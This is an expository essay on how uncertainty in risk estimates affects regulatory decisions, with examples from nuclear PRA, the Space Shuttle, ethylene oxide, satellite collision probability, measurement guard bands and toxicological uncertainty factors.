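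Estimates of a whole system's risk usually can't be checked until accidents happen. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, describes nuclear PRA results as generally inaccurate and imprecise, and gives omissions as one of the main reasons. Omitting an accident sequence always makes the total too low. In a case study, Zhu removed the common-cause failures of a reactor's cooling-water pumps from the analysis and estimated how much the risk would rise if the operator could leave a pump out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. The incomplete analysis greatly underestimated the increase, although the usual measures of importance had ranked two of the missing failures fairly low.

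### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough to test the estimates of its risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA's management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

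Evidence against the low figure existed before Challenger. Feynman cited a range safety officer's count of earlier rocket flights, in which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and below 1 in 100 with great care. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. They were treating the need for a safe vehicle as evidence that the vehicle was safe.

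The space shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011, and NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been the managers' 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure for practical purposes and fits the engineers' figure well. The risk is still uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

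That interval also assumes that the risk stayed the same for thirty years, which it did not. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used three decades of flight experience to re-estimate the risk of the early flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 per flight, compared with about 1 in 90 for the last missions. By that estimate, the managers had understated the risk by a factor of about 10,000, and even an engineer who said 1 in 100 had understated it by a factor of ten.

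The reconstruction is also an estimate, made by people who knew what had gone wrong. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the first 24 missions had only an 8% chance of all returning safely, as they did. So either NASA was lucky or the figure is somewhat too high. Still, those 24 successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a risk of 1 in 50 per flight would have had a 62% chance of the same record.

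### Ethylene oxide

The ammonia teams disagreed mostly about how often accidents happen. When a pollutant leaks steadily, people may agree on how much is in the air but disagree about how much harm it does. Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment and make other chemicals, causes cancer. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that breathing one microgram per cubic metre for a lifetime would add a cancer risk of about 5 in 1,000. In 2020 the Texas environmental regulator calculated that breathing 4.3 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime would add a risk of 1 in 100,000. That is about 2.3 in a million for one microgram, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000.

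Both agencies relied on the same study of American workers exposed to the gas. These workers had breathed far more of it than a plant's neighbours do, so each agency had to choose a curve to extend the results to low doses. EPA chose one that rises steeply at first and then flattens out, and counted breast cancer as well as lymphatic cancers. Texas chose a curve without the steep start and counted only lymphatic cancers. It argued that EPA's curve implied more deaths among the workers than had occurred. EPA considered the Texas figure but decided in 2022 to keep its own.

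Suppose that the air at the house nearest a sterilising plant contains an average of 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre. By EPA's estimate, someone who lives there for a lifetime has an extra cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the 1 in 10,000 that EPA ordinarily treats as the most it will accept. By the Texas estimate, the same exposure carries a risk of about 1 in 2 million, less than a two-hundredth of that limit.

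Counting cancers among the neighbours would not show which estimate is right. EPA's figure implies 10 extra cases among 10,000 people who breathed that air all their lives, and the Texas figure implies almost none. About 4,000 of those people would develop cancer anyway, and that number would vary by about 50 by chance.

### Deliberate caution

Analysts often bias risk estimates on purpose. When they do not know a value, they choose one that should overstate the risk and call the result conservative. For example, NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) lists the practice of assuming that a fire damages a cable if the cable's exact route is unknown. The participants rated this practice among the more significant sources of uncertainty in fire analyses.

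Pessimistic assumptions are attractive because a plant that meets a risk limit under them should also meet it under realistic ones, but cautious assumptions multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates a plant's risk by multiplying four numbers together and doubles each one to be safe, which makes the result 16 times too high. If the plant's true yearly risk is 8 in a million, its estimated risk is 1.3 in 10,000. It fails a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though its true risk is about a twelfth of that limit. A second plant, whose analyst used realistic values, has an estimated risk of 9 in 100,000 and passes, although it is eleven times as dangerous as the first.

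Anyone who reads only the two results will misjudge both stations. The distance between an estimate and the limit depends on both how safe the station is and how cautious the analyst was, and the final number does not show how much is due to each. A reader also cannot assume that the result is too high overall, because the same analysis may double four of its inputs and leave out earthquakes, and nobody can be sure which error is larger.

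Cautious assumptions also distort comparisons within a single plant. Sparre and Authén (2019), in *Challenges in Risk Informed Decision Making*, give an example from a Swedish nuclear analysis. Standby pumps might have to start early or late in an accident, and the batteries needed to start them might be flat in the later stages. To keep the model simple, the modellers assumed that the batteries would never be available. This had little effect on the total risk, but it gave unrealistic results when analysts asked which power sources mattered most.

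In another of their examples, heavy snow could collapse a roof at one plant and damage some of the emergency diesel generators but not others. The chance of a collapse was very uncertain, so both the calculated risk and its uncertainty depended on which equipment was in service. Operators who follow such a calculation from day to day may see the risk rise or fall only because the result depends more or less on a doubtful assumption. Sparre and Authén recommend recording every such assumption, with the likely direction and size of its effect, so that analysts can test the important ones. The Forsmark nuclear plant keeps a database for this purpose.

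### Prescribing the method

One way to reduce disagreement between analysts is to prescribe the method and software, as the Dutch do. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that a company needs compelling arguments to depart from the published guidelines. Prescribing software alone would not be enough. Lauridsen and colleagues note that analysts using the same program have often obtained significantly different results because they chose different inputs.

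If the authorities prescribe the inputs as well, most of the scatter should disappear. Two companies with identical tanks will get nearly the same answer, and neither can gain by hiring a more optimistic consultant. This is a benefit, since the ammonia exercise showed that the choice of team could decide whether someone may build a house. But the bias remains, because if the prescribed failure rate for a tank is ten times too low, every tank in the country will be assessed with the same error, and no second team will report a different figure that might alert the regulator.

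A uniform bias would do little harm if the regulator knew its size, because a stricter limit could offset it. The ammonia results suggest that the bias is unlikely to be uniform. Analysts understand a leak from a short pipe much better than a spill of ammonia onto water, so one prescribed model may be nearly right for an inland plant and badly wrong for a port. A single limit would then be stricter in effect for one than for the other, even though both companies followed the same rules.

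In Britain, HSE carries out the assessments for land-use planning itself, which gives some of the same consistency. HSE starts from standard failure rates, but its experts can adjust them based on a site's safety report or an inspection. A company can therefore get credit for an extra safety valve, which the Dutch method does not allow. But the result again depends partly on an expert's judgement, though all the experts work for the same organisation.

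## Which summary of an uncertain estimate is compared with the limit

Analysts who account for the uncertainty in a risk estimate get a range of possible values for the true risk, some more probable than others. The nuclear station's estimate of 3 in 100,000 is one point in such a range. To compare the range with a limit of 1 in 10,000, the regulator has to reduce it to a single number, and the usual ways of doing this can give opposite answers about whether the station meets the limit.

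### Median, mean and percentile

Suppose the station's analysts describe their epistemic uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a quantity that cannot be negative and whose estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. Its median and error factor define it, where the error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The true risk is equally likely to be above or below the median and has a 5% chance of being above the 95th percentile. The median here is 3 in 100,000, so if the error factor is 10, the 95th percentile is 3 in 10,000.

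The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The formulas use σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk, and Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

chance of exceeding the limit = 1 − Φ(ln(limit / median) / σ)

With an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 8 in 100,000. The true risk has about a 20% chance of exceeding the limit. The station therefore passes if the regulator uses the median or the mean, and fails if it uses the 95th percentile. Whether a 20% chance is acceptable depends on how large a chance of exceeding the limit the regulator will tolerate, which it chooses separately from the limit.

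The table shows what happens if the analysts become surer or less sure of the same median. Risks are per 100,000 a year, so the limit is 10.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Approximate chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 9 | 4% |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 30 | 20% |
| 30 | 3 | 25 | 90 | 28% |

With an error factor of 3, the station passes on all three single-number summaries. With an error factor of 30, it fails on the mean, although the plant and the median are unchanged. The mean reaches the limit at an error factor of about 13. It rises with uncertainty because the true risk can exceed the median by more than it can fall below it. A true risk ten times the median is 27 in 100,000 above it, while one a tenth of the median is only 2.7 in 100,000 below it.

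A regulator who used the median would treat all three rows alike. That is hard to defend, because the neighbours' risk is seven times as likely to be above the limit in the last row as in the first.

### The argument for the mean

Decision theory offers a direct argument for using the mean. The argument assumes that the regulator has to decide now, without learning more first, and can express doubts about the risk as probabilities. It also assumes that the regulator cares about whether people come to harm, not about how well analysts understood the danger beforehand. Finally, it assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total.

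Consider two stations with the same benefits. Analysts know that the first has a yearly risk of 8 in 100,000. They think the second has a 90% chance of being very safe, with a risk of 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes its risk 71 in 100,000. The chance of an accident at the second station next year is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 71/100,000 = 8/100,000

This is the mean, and it equals the risk at the first station. If the four assumptions hold, a regulator who accepts one station has no reason to refuse the other. The second station would look eight times as safe as the first if judged by its median, 1 in 100,000, and nearly nine times as dangerous if judged by its 95th percentile, 71 in 100,000.

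The argument shows which number measures the chance of harm in a single decision, but not that the regulator should compare that number with a limit. Someone who maximised expected utility would weigh the station's costs and benefits directly instead of applying a limit.

American nuclear regulation compares mean estimates with its guidelines. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) covers changes to a reactor's licence and sets guidelines for the frequency of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel). If a change would raise that frequency by less than 1 in a million a year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the reactor's total core damage frequency. If the increase would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, the operator has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The operator uses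 mean values for these comparisons because the NRC developed the guidelines for use with means.

The NRC's choice of the mean also has a practical advantage. An analyst can add the mean risk from fires to the mean risk from earthquakes and get the mean of the total. But adding the 95th percentiles of ten independent hazards would give a figure that the total could reach only if most of the ten were near their worst at once.

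Using the mean is also somewhat cautious. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC paper that found the mean in a typical nuclear PRA lies around the 70th to 80th percentile. For a lognormal estimate, those percentiles correspond to error factors between about 6 and 16. In the station example, with an error factor of 10, the mean is at the 76th percentile.

### How a mean can be too low

An analyst can easily calculate a mean that is too low. Suppose each of the station's two emergency pumps has a mean failure probability of 1 in 100, and there are no common causes of failure. Multiplying the means gives 1 in 10,000 for both pumps failing. But analysts usually estimate both probabilities from the same records, and records that make one pump look too reliable do the same for the other. If the shared estimate is lognormal with an error factor of 10, the correct mean for both pumps failing is about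 7 in 10,000. Drouin and colleagues call this link between the estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation. It is separate from common-cause failures, so allowing for one does not account for the other.

A mean also reflects only the uncertainty that analysts have put into the distribution. The NRC accepts that analysts cannot treat doubts about models and omissions as formally as doubts about failure rates. Stated error ranges are often too narrow, as the European exercises with several teams suggested. If the station's analysts report an error factor of 10 when 30 would be justified, they will report a mean of 8 in 100,000 instead of 25, and the station will wrongly pass.

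The mean is especially sensitive to the highest values, which analysts usually know least about. With an error factor of 10, the top 5% of the distribution contributes 40% of the mean, and with an error factor of 30, it contributes two-thirds. Two teams could agree on almost everything about a station and still estimate different mean risks because they disagree about a few very unlikely but very bad possibilities.

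### The case for an upper percentile

People who want the regulator to use the 95th percentile, or something like it, reject one or more of the assumptions behind the mean.

Some critics of using the mean think uncertainty about a probability is bad in itself. Suppose someone can win a prize by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people choose the first urn, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. They often choose it again if black wins instead, although red and black cannot both have less than an even chance in the second urn. Defenders of the mean regard this as a mistake that a regulator should not copy. A regulator acts for the public and so arguably should respect what the public dislikes, but ambiguity aversion alone seems a weak reason to refuse a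 power station, because other people would have to go without its electricity.

A better argument against using the mean is that a limit is a promise. If the regulator has promised the neighbours that their risk will not exceed 1 in 10,000, a 20% chance that it does is a 20% chance of breaking the promise. Using the mean allows an 80% chance of a tolerable risk to offset that 20% chance of an intolerable one. A defender of the mean can answer that, on the available evidence, a neighbour's chance of dying is 8 in 100,000, which is below the limit. The disagreement is about whether the promise concerns the chance of death as judged from the evidence or the actual rate at which such stations would have accidents. If it concerns the actual rate, the regulator should look at the probability of exceeding the limit. Requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit is the same as requiring that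 probability to be below 5%.

Epistemic uncertainty matters more when one decision affects a large group. Suppose a country builds 100 stations to a single design and runs each for forty years. If the design has a known yearly risk of 8 in 100,000 per station, the expected number of accidents is 0.32, and the chance of three or more is 0.4%. Now suppose the design has a 10% chance of the hidden flaw described above. The expected number is still 0.32, but the chance of three or more accidents is 5.4%, more than twelve times as high, because all the stations would share the flaw. If three accidents are more than three times as bad as one, a regulator who maximises expected utility should prefer the design with the known risk. This argument is consistent with decision theory, and it shows that the mean risk for one station is not enough to judge a design used for a hundred.

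The regulator may also be able to study a station further before deciding, which would be useless for the station with a known risk but very useful for the one that may have a hidden flaw. The flaw accounts for 89% of that station's mean risk. If an inspection could reliably detect it, and the regulator refused permission whenever it was found, the mean risk would fall from 8 in 100,000 to 0.9 in 100,000, and the station would still have a 90% chance of opening. The regulator could not tell from the mean alone that the inspection is worthwhile.

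These arguments support considering the spread of an estimate, but they do not show that the 95th percentile is the right number to compare with the limit. Its obvious fault is that it does not reflect how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Suppose a station has a 96% chance of a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 4% chance of a yearly risk of 1 in 100. Its 95th percentile is 1 in 100,000, so it passes easily, even though its mean is 41 in 100,000, four times the limit.

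The same fault can make a more uncertain estimate look better. Two lognormal estimates, each with a mean of 3 in 100,000, have 95th percentiles of about 12 in 100,000 and 6 in 100,000 if their error factors are 15 and 100 respectively. If the limit lies between those percentiles, the less certain estimate passes and the more certain one fails. With the mean held fixed, more uncertainty moves most of the distribution towards zero and raises the few very high values, which lie above the 95th percentile and so don't affect it.

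For a lognormal estimate, the 95th percentile is at most about 3.9 times the mean. A regulator who switches from the mean to the 95th percentile without changing the limit therefore makes the requirement up to about four times as strict, so a limit is incomplete until the regulator specifies which summary to compare with it.

### Cautious best estimates

Some analysts prefer a compromise known as a cautious best estimate. They use realistic values where the evidence is good and lean towards overstating the risk where the evidence is poor. This takes much less work than estimating a full distribution, and it gives neighbours some protection against the analysts' ignorance. But the result has no exact meaning, because nobody can say which percentile it corresponds to.

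When an analyst multiplies cautious inputs, the result can lie at a far higher percentile than any of them. Suppose a station's risk is the product of four independent numbers, each lognormal with a 95th percentile 3 times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile of each gets 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the median risk, which is roughly the 99.95th percentile. The 95th percentile of the product is only 9 times the median, because all four numbers are unlikely to be high together. A regulator who wants an upper percentile should therefore ask for the percentile of the final result.

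Cautious inputs also distort comparisons between dangers, as the battery assumption did in the Swedish analysis, and this can misdirect spending. Suppose the realistic yearly risks are 5 in a million from fire and 20 in a million from pump failures, but the analysts have multiplied the fire risk by ten to be safe. Fire then appears larger, at 50 in a million, and an operator who can afford to fix only one will fix fire, which is actually the smaller risk. Drouin and colleagues warn that conservative estimates can hide the real contributors to risk.

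A correctly calculated percentile can mislead in the same way if the operator ranks dangers by it, because poorly understood dangers then rank above well understood ones with the same mean. That ranking is wrong for deciding what to fix, though it may be right for deciding what to study.

### When worse data lower the computed risk

When a satellite is due to pass close to another object, analysts compute a probability of collision from tracking data. NASA and the French and Japanese space agencies compare this probability with a threshold at the time they have to decide whether to move the satellite, according to Hejduk and Snow in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*. A typical threshold is 1 in 10,000.

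The objects collide if the distance between them at their closest approach is less than their combined radius, R. Suppose the tracking data predict a direct hit, with a miss distance of zero, and the error in the relative position has a standard deviation of s in each direction. The computed probability is then

p = 1 − e^(−R²/2s²)

If R is 10 metres and s is 100 metres, p is about 5 in 1,000, and the operator moves the satellite. If s is 1 kilometre, p is about 5 in 100,000, half the threshold, and the operator does nothing. Only the tracking error has changed. It is ten times larger, so the possible positions spread over an area a hundred times as large, while the area in which the objects would collide stays the same. Once s exceeds about 700 metres, no tracking result could make p reach the threshold.

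Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017) that it comes from treating epistemic uncertainty as aleatory. If a faulty thruster pushed one of the satellites in a random direction, a stronger push really would make a collision less likely. Poor tracking does not move the satellites, which are either on a collision course or not. Like the mean of an uncertain risk estimate, the computed probability is an average over the analyst's ignorance.

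A NASA team used a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 to identify high-risk encounters. Balch and colleagues calculated what share of real collision courses this threshold would detect. It would detect about 91% if the position error was ten times the combined radius, 65% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. Lowering the threshold would help in some cases, but the detection rate would still depend on the quality of the data, so each encounter would need its own threshold.

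They also proved a general result, the false confidence theorem. Any smooth probability distribution puts very little probability inside a small enough region, even one that contains the true position. An analyst will therefore almost always give a high probability to the false statement that the true position is outside that region. In most subjects this is harmless because nobody cares about such statements. For satellites, the positions that would mean a collision form such a region, so the false statement is that the satellite is safe.

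The result does not carry over directly to the nuclear station, because the values that would make the station unacceptable are all those above 1 in 10,000, which is not a small region. If the station's median stays at 3 in 100,000, more uncertainty raises the chance of exceeding the limit. But a similar reversal is possible for power stations when the mean stays fixed instead, as the percentile example above shows.

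### Replies to the dilution argument

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman accept that a diluted probability is no evidence that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but only because few pairs of cars are. Even so, they think operators should treat a diluted probability like any other when deciding whether to move. A manoeuvre can fail, for example if a thruster sticks, and it interrupts the satellite's work, so they want positive evidence of danger before ordering one. Operators can often wait for better evidence, because they usually discover a close approach about a week ahead, when the errors are large, and further tracking reduces them. Waiting does not help if the last moment for a manoeuvre arrives while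 the data are still poor.

The meaning of a computed collision probability depends on which group of encounters it describes. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, shows that the standard calculation assumes that, before any tracking, every miss distance and direction in the plane of the encounter is equally likely. If real encounters are distributed this way, the computed probability is accurate. Among 20,000 encounters with a predicted direct hit and a position error of 1 kilometre, about one would then end in a collision. To be sure of preventing it, an operator would have to manoeuvre in all 20,000. Balch and colleagues consider only the one real collision course and find that the threshold misses it. Both calculations are correct, but the first concerns how often such encounters end in a collision, and the second concerns whether the threshold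 detects a real collision course.

Morris and colleagues, however, do not think it is safe to assume that all misses happen equally often just because there is no reason to favour one over another. They added up the computed collision probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024 and got about 0.012. They consider it questionable at best to infer from this that about 12 in 1,000 such telescopes would have been hit. The same caution applies to the argument for the mean, because a mean calculated from probabilities that express someone's ignorance is only as reliable as those probabilities.

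### Interval estimates

Another approach is to express the uncertainty as a range instead of a single number. In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) find that the usual estimate of collision probability can be badly biased, and recommend estimating the miss distance itself. An analyst can then check whether the range for that distance includes any values at which the objects would collide.

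A regulator can treat a power station in the same way. An interval estimate may lie entirely below the limit, entirely above it, or across it. For a lognormal estimate, the 90% interval runs from the median divided by the error factor to the median multiplied by it. With a median of 3 in 100,000 and an error factor of 3, the interval runs from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, entirely below the limit. With an error factor of 10, it runs from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000 and crosses the limit. If a station had a median of 5 in 10,000 and an error factor of 3, its whole interval would be above the limit.

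Requiring the whole 90% interval to be below the limit is the same test as requiring the 95th percentile to be below it. But the interval also helps distinguish a station that is probably too dangerous from one whose risk is too uncertain to judge, while a test of the 95th percentile alone would fail both. The regulator still needs a rule for intervals that cross the limit.

Analysts use two kinds of interval, which can differ. A 90% credible interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the analyst's starting assumptions. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 90% of repetitions. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) points out that this guarantees nothing about any particular repetition.

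Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, give an example with satellites that collide if they pass within 2.00 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, so they collide, but the measured distance is 5.00 with an error of 2.50. The credible interval, calculated with the usual assumption that all positions are equally likely beforehand, runs from 2.01 to 9.57, entirely within the safe range. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 8.63, which includes distances at which the satellites would collide. An operator would conclude from the credible interval that the satellites will miss, but from the confidence interval that the data cannot settle the matter.

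When Cunen and colleagues simulated this near-collision many times, their confidence method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time, however noisy the data were. The standard method made this error more often as the noise increased. This favours the confidence method when the main worry is failing to detect a real collision. But the simulation fixed the true distance just inside the danger zone, so it does not show how often each method would be wrong across the encounters operators meet, most of which are harmless.

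Acting on intervals can require many more manoeuvres. Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw a region of uncertainty around each object's position and move the satellite if the regions overlap, which caps the risk of missing a real collision course at a level the operator chooses. In a simple version with a 95% region for the relative position and a combined radius of 10 metres, the operator would move whenever the predicted miss distance was below about 255 metres if the position error were 100 metres, or below about 2.5 kilometres if it were 1 kilometre. If all misses were equally common, the larger error would lead to about ninety times as many manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues object to the cautious alternatives they examined partly because of the extra work, especially as new radar detects more objects. Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposals to replace the collision probability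 present only the theory and don't address such practical questions.

For industrial plants, the main difficulty is that realistic intervals are very wide. Even after the teams that assessed the ammonia plant adopted common assumptions, their highest estimate of an accident's frequency was typically about 44 times their lowest. An interval that wide, centred on the estimate on a logarithmic scale, crosses the limit unless the estimate and the limit differ by a factor of at least 6.6. The station's median of 3 in 100,000 is below its limit by a factor of only 3.3, so an interval that wide around the median would cross the limit.

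## Safety margins and the cost of each kind of error

The gap needed between the station's estimated risk and its limit depends on how uncertain the estimate is and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Approving a dangerous station exposes its neighbours to a risk the regulator meant to rule out, while refusing a safe one wastes money and leaves people without its electricity. A regulator who thinks the first mistake is much worse should demand a wider gap.

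### Guard bands

Engineers face the same problem when they measure a product to check that it meets its specification. The main guidance, from a joint committee of international measurement organisations, is JCGM 106, *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012). It distinguishes the limit on a product's true value from the acceptance limit, which applies to its measured value. The gap between the two is the guard band. For the station, the risk limit applies to the true risk, the acceptance limit applies to the estimate, and the guard band is the safety margin.

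A regulator makes a false acceptance when it approves a station whose true risk is above the risk limit, and a false rejection when it refuses one whose true risk is below it. If there is no guard band and a measurement falls almost exactly on the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong whichever way it goes. OIML calls deciding without a guard band "shared risk", because the buyer and the seller share the consequences of mistakes. People who use this approach usually cap the measurement uncertainty. For example, an inspector of measuring instruments may have to know an instrument's error to within a third of the largest error allowed. Nobody could estimate the risk of a nuclear station precisely enough to meet a comparable condition.

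In an OIML example, a factory makes resistors that should have a resistance of 1,500 ohms, give or take 0.2, but 10 in every 100 fall outside that range. The factory tests them with a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 0.04 ohms. If it ships every resistor that measures within 0.2 ohms of the target, then out of every 100 it makes, it will ship about 2 faulty ones and scrap about 4 good ones. If it adds a guard band by tightening the acceptance limit to 0.18 ohms, it will ship only 1 faulty resistor but scrap 7 good ones, which is 44% of everything it scraps. With the same meter, the factory can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but a better meter would reduce both.

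A guard band can also lie on the lenient side of the limit. Police want to be nearly certain that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. OIML calculates that with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%, they should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more, so that there is at least a 99.9% chance that the driver broke the limit. The police let many speeding drivers go free (false acceptances) to avoid fining a few who kept to the limit (false rejections).

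Two features of the resistor example do not apply to power stations. The factory can check a sample of its resistors with a much better meter to learn how often its ordinary test is wrong, but a regulator has no better instrument for measuring a station's risk. OIML also assumes that engineers have corrected for every important systematic error they know of. In a risk assessment, omissions may be the largest error, and a guard band based on random scatter does not allow for them.

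### Setting the margin from the costs

OIML treats the choice of an acceptance limit as a business or policy decision, because it depends on the consequences of mistakes. If someone can state those consequences as costs, decision theory gives a rule. Let p be the probability that the station's true risk is above the limit, c_A the cost of a false acceptance and c_R the cost of a false rejection. Each cost is the loss compared with making the right decision. Accepting the station has an expected cost of p × c_A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_R. Accepting is better if

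p × c_A < (1 − p) × c_R

which rearranges to

p < c_R / (c_A + c_R)

If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the regulator should accept the station only if p is below 1/20, or 5%. This is the same as the 95th-percentile test, which requires a median below 1 in 100,000 when the error factor is 10. The station fails because its median is three times that. Its probability of exceeding the limit is about 20%, so it would pass only if a false acceptance were at most about four times as bad as a false rejection.

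The table gives the highest passing median for other costs and error factors. Risks are per 100,000 a year, so the limit appears as 10.

| Cost of false acceptance ÷ cost of false rejection | Highest acceptable p | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 | Error factor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20% | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 5% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

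An operator can therefore pass either by making the station safer or by learning more about it. If further study reduced the station's error factor from 10 to 3 and left the median at 3 in 100,000, the station would pass even at a cost ratio of 19. This rewards useful research but equally rewards analysts who understate their uncertainty.

OIML describes how to calculate these probabilities mainly for errors that follow a bell curve. *Risk-aware decisions* (2025) extends the calculation of acceptance limits to any chosen probability of error and to other distributions, which matters for risk estimates because their distributions are usually lopsided.

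The rule has the same flaw as a test of the 95th percentile, because it assigns the same cost to every false acceptance, however far the true risk is above the limit. Suppose the cost ratio is 4, the error factor is 30 and the median is just under 1.8 in 100,000. The station passes, yet its mean risk is about 15 in 100,000, or 1.5 times the limit. A regulator can guard against this by also requiring the mean to be below the limit.

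It is also hard to find a basis for a ratio such as 19. Suppose that refusing a safe station wastes £2 billion. A station with a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000, three times the limit, has a 1.2% chance of an accident in forty years. If an accident costs £50 billion, the expected loss from wrongly accepting the station is about £600 million. On these figures a false rejection costs more than three times as much as a false acceptance, so the regulator should set the acceptance limit above the risk limit, as the police do with their radar.

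Few regulators would do so, because a limit on individual risk protects each neighbour regardless of the total cost. The value of c_A therefore has to include the wrong of exposing someone to more risk than the limit allows, which accounting cannot measure. A regulator who adopts a 5% test because it is customary has still chosen a ratio of 19 to 1, and the formula at least makes that choice visible.

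### Whether analysts should weigh the errors

The philosopher Richard Rudner used the same reasoning in 1953 to argue that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. On Rudner's view, an analyst who writes "the station meets its limit" despite a 20% chance that it does not has judged how much the neighbours' safety matters relative to the operator's money.

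Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. The analyst can report a 20% probability that the station exceeds its limit, and the regulator can decide whether 20% is too high. A Hoover Institution publication on quantitative risk analysis similarly argues that an analysis should rest on facts and be independent of the decision-maker's preferences, which apply when someone decides what to do.

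Jeffrey's division of labour lets several people use the same report. A regulator licensing the station may want to be cautious. But an emergency planner who has one ambulance, and must place it near either the station or a chemical works, needs to know which is more dangerous. If the station's analysts have exaggerated its risk to protect the neighbours, the planner may put the ambulance in the wrong place.

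Rudner's own answer was that an analyst who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. This seems weak, because an analyst can state a degree of belief without claiming that it is the only correct one. Heather Douglas gave a better rejoinder in 2000. She argued that scientists make uncertain choices throughout their research, before they reach a final number, for example when they classify a borderline tissue sample as cancerous or healthy, and that the consequences of error bear on those choices too.

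Risk assessment involves many such choices. Analysts in the ammonia exercise, for example, had to decide whether to count accidents in which a truck moves off while connected to the plant. Counting them may overstate the risk, and leaving them out may understate it. Analysts have to settle most of these choices before the regulator sees anything, because there are far too many possible ways of modelling the plant to give each one a probability and pass them all on.

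Jeffrey's view therefore works for the final comparison with the limit but not for every step before it. The regulator should decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, since the public can hold a regulator to account for that decision. Analysts can keep their own influence small by using realistic values where possible and reporting how much the result changes under the alternatives they rejected.

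### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists rarely keep the two roles apart. They need to find a dose of a chemical that is safe for people, but usually have data only from animals. They start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study and divide it by several uncertainty factors. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the usual formula:

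safe dose for people = animal dose without observed harm / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

U_A allows for differences between animals and people, and is commonly 10. U_H allows for unusually sensitive people, such as pregnant women, and is also commonly 10. U_S, which is normally below 10, applies when a study was too short to show the effects of long exposure. U_D ranges from 1 to 100 and allows for missing studies. M, normally below 10, covers anything else that experts consider relevant. Suppose mice show no harm after 90 days at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. If U_A and U_H are 10, U_S is 3, and U_D and M are 1, toxicologists would divide 30 by 300 and get a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day.

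The result, which toxicologists call a reference dose, is supposed to be unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. That description doesn't specify how unlikely the harm is or how much risk counts as appreciable, so a single number combines an estimate of how chemicals act with a judgement of how careful to be. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that such rules often make it hard to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it.

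Better knowledge can show that a larger uncertainty factor is needed. If researchers discovered that people are 30 times as sensitive to a chemical as rats are, the usual factor of 10 would have been too small. An uncertainty factor allows for doubt, but it is also partly a guess about whether the true value is higher or lower than the estimate.

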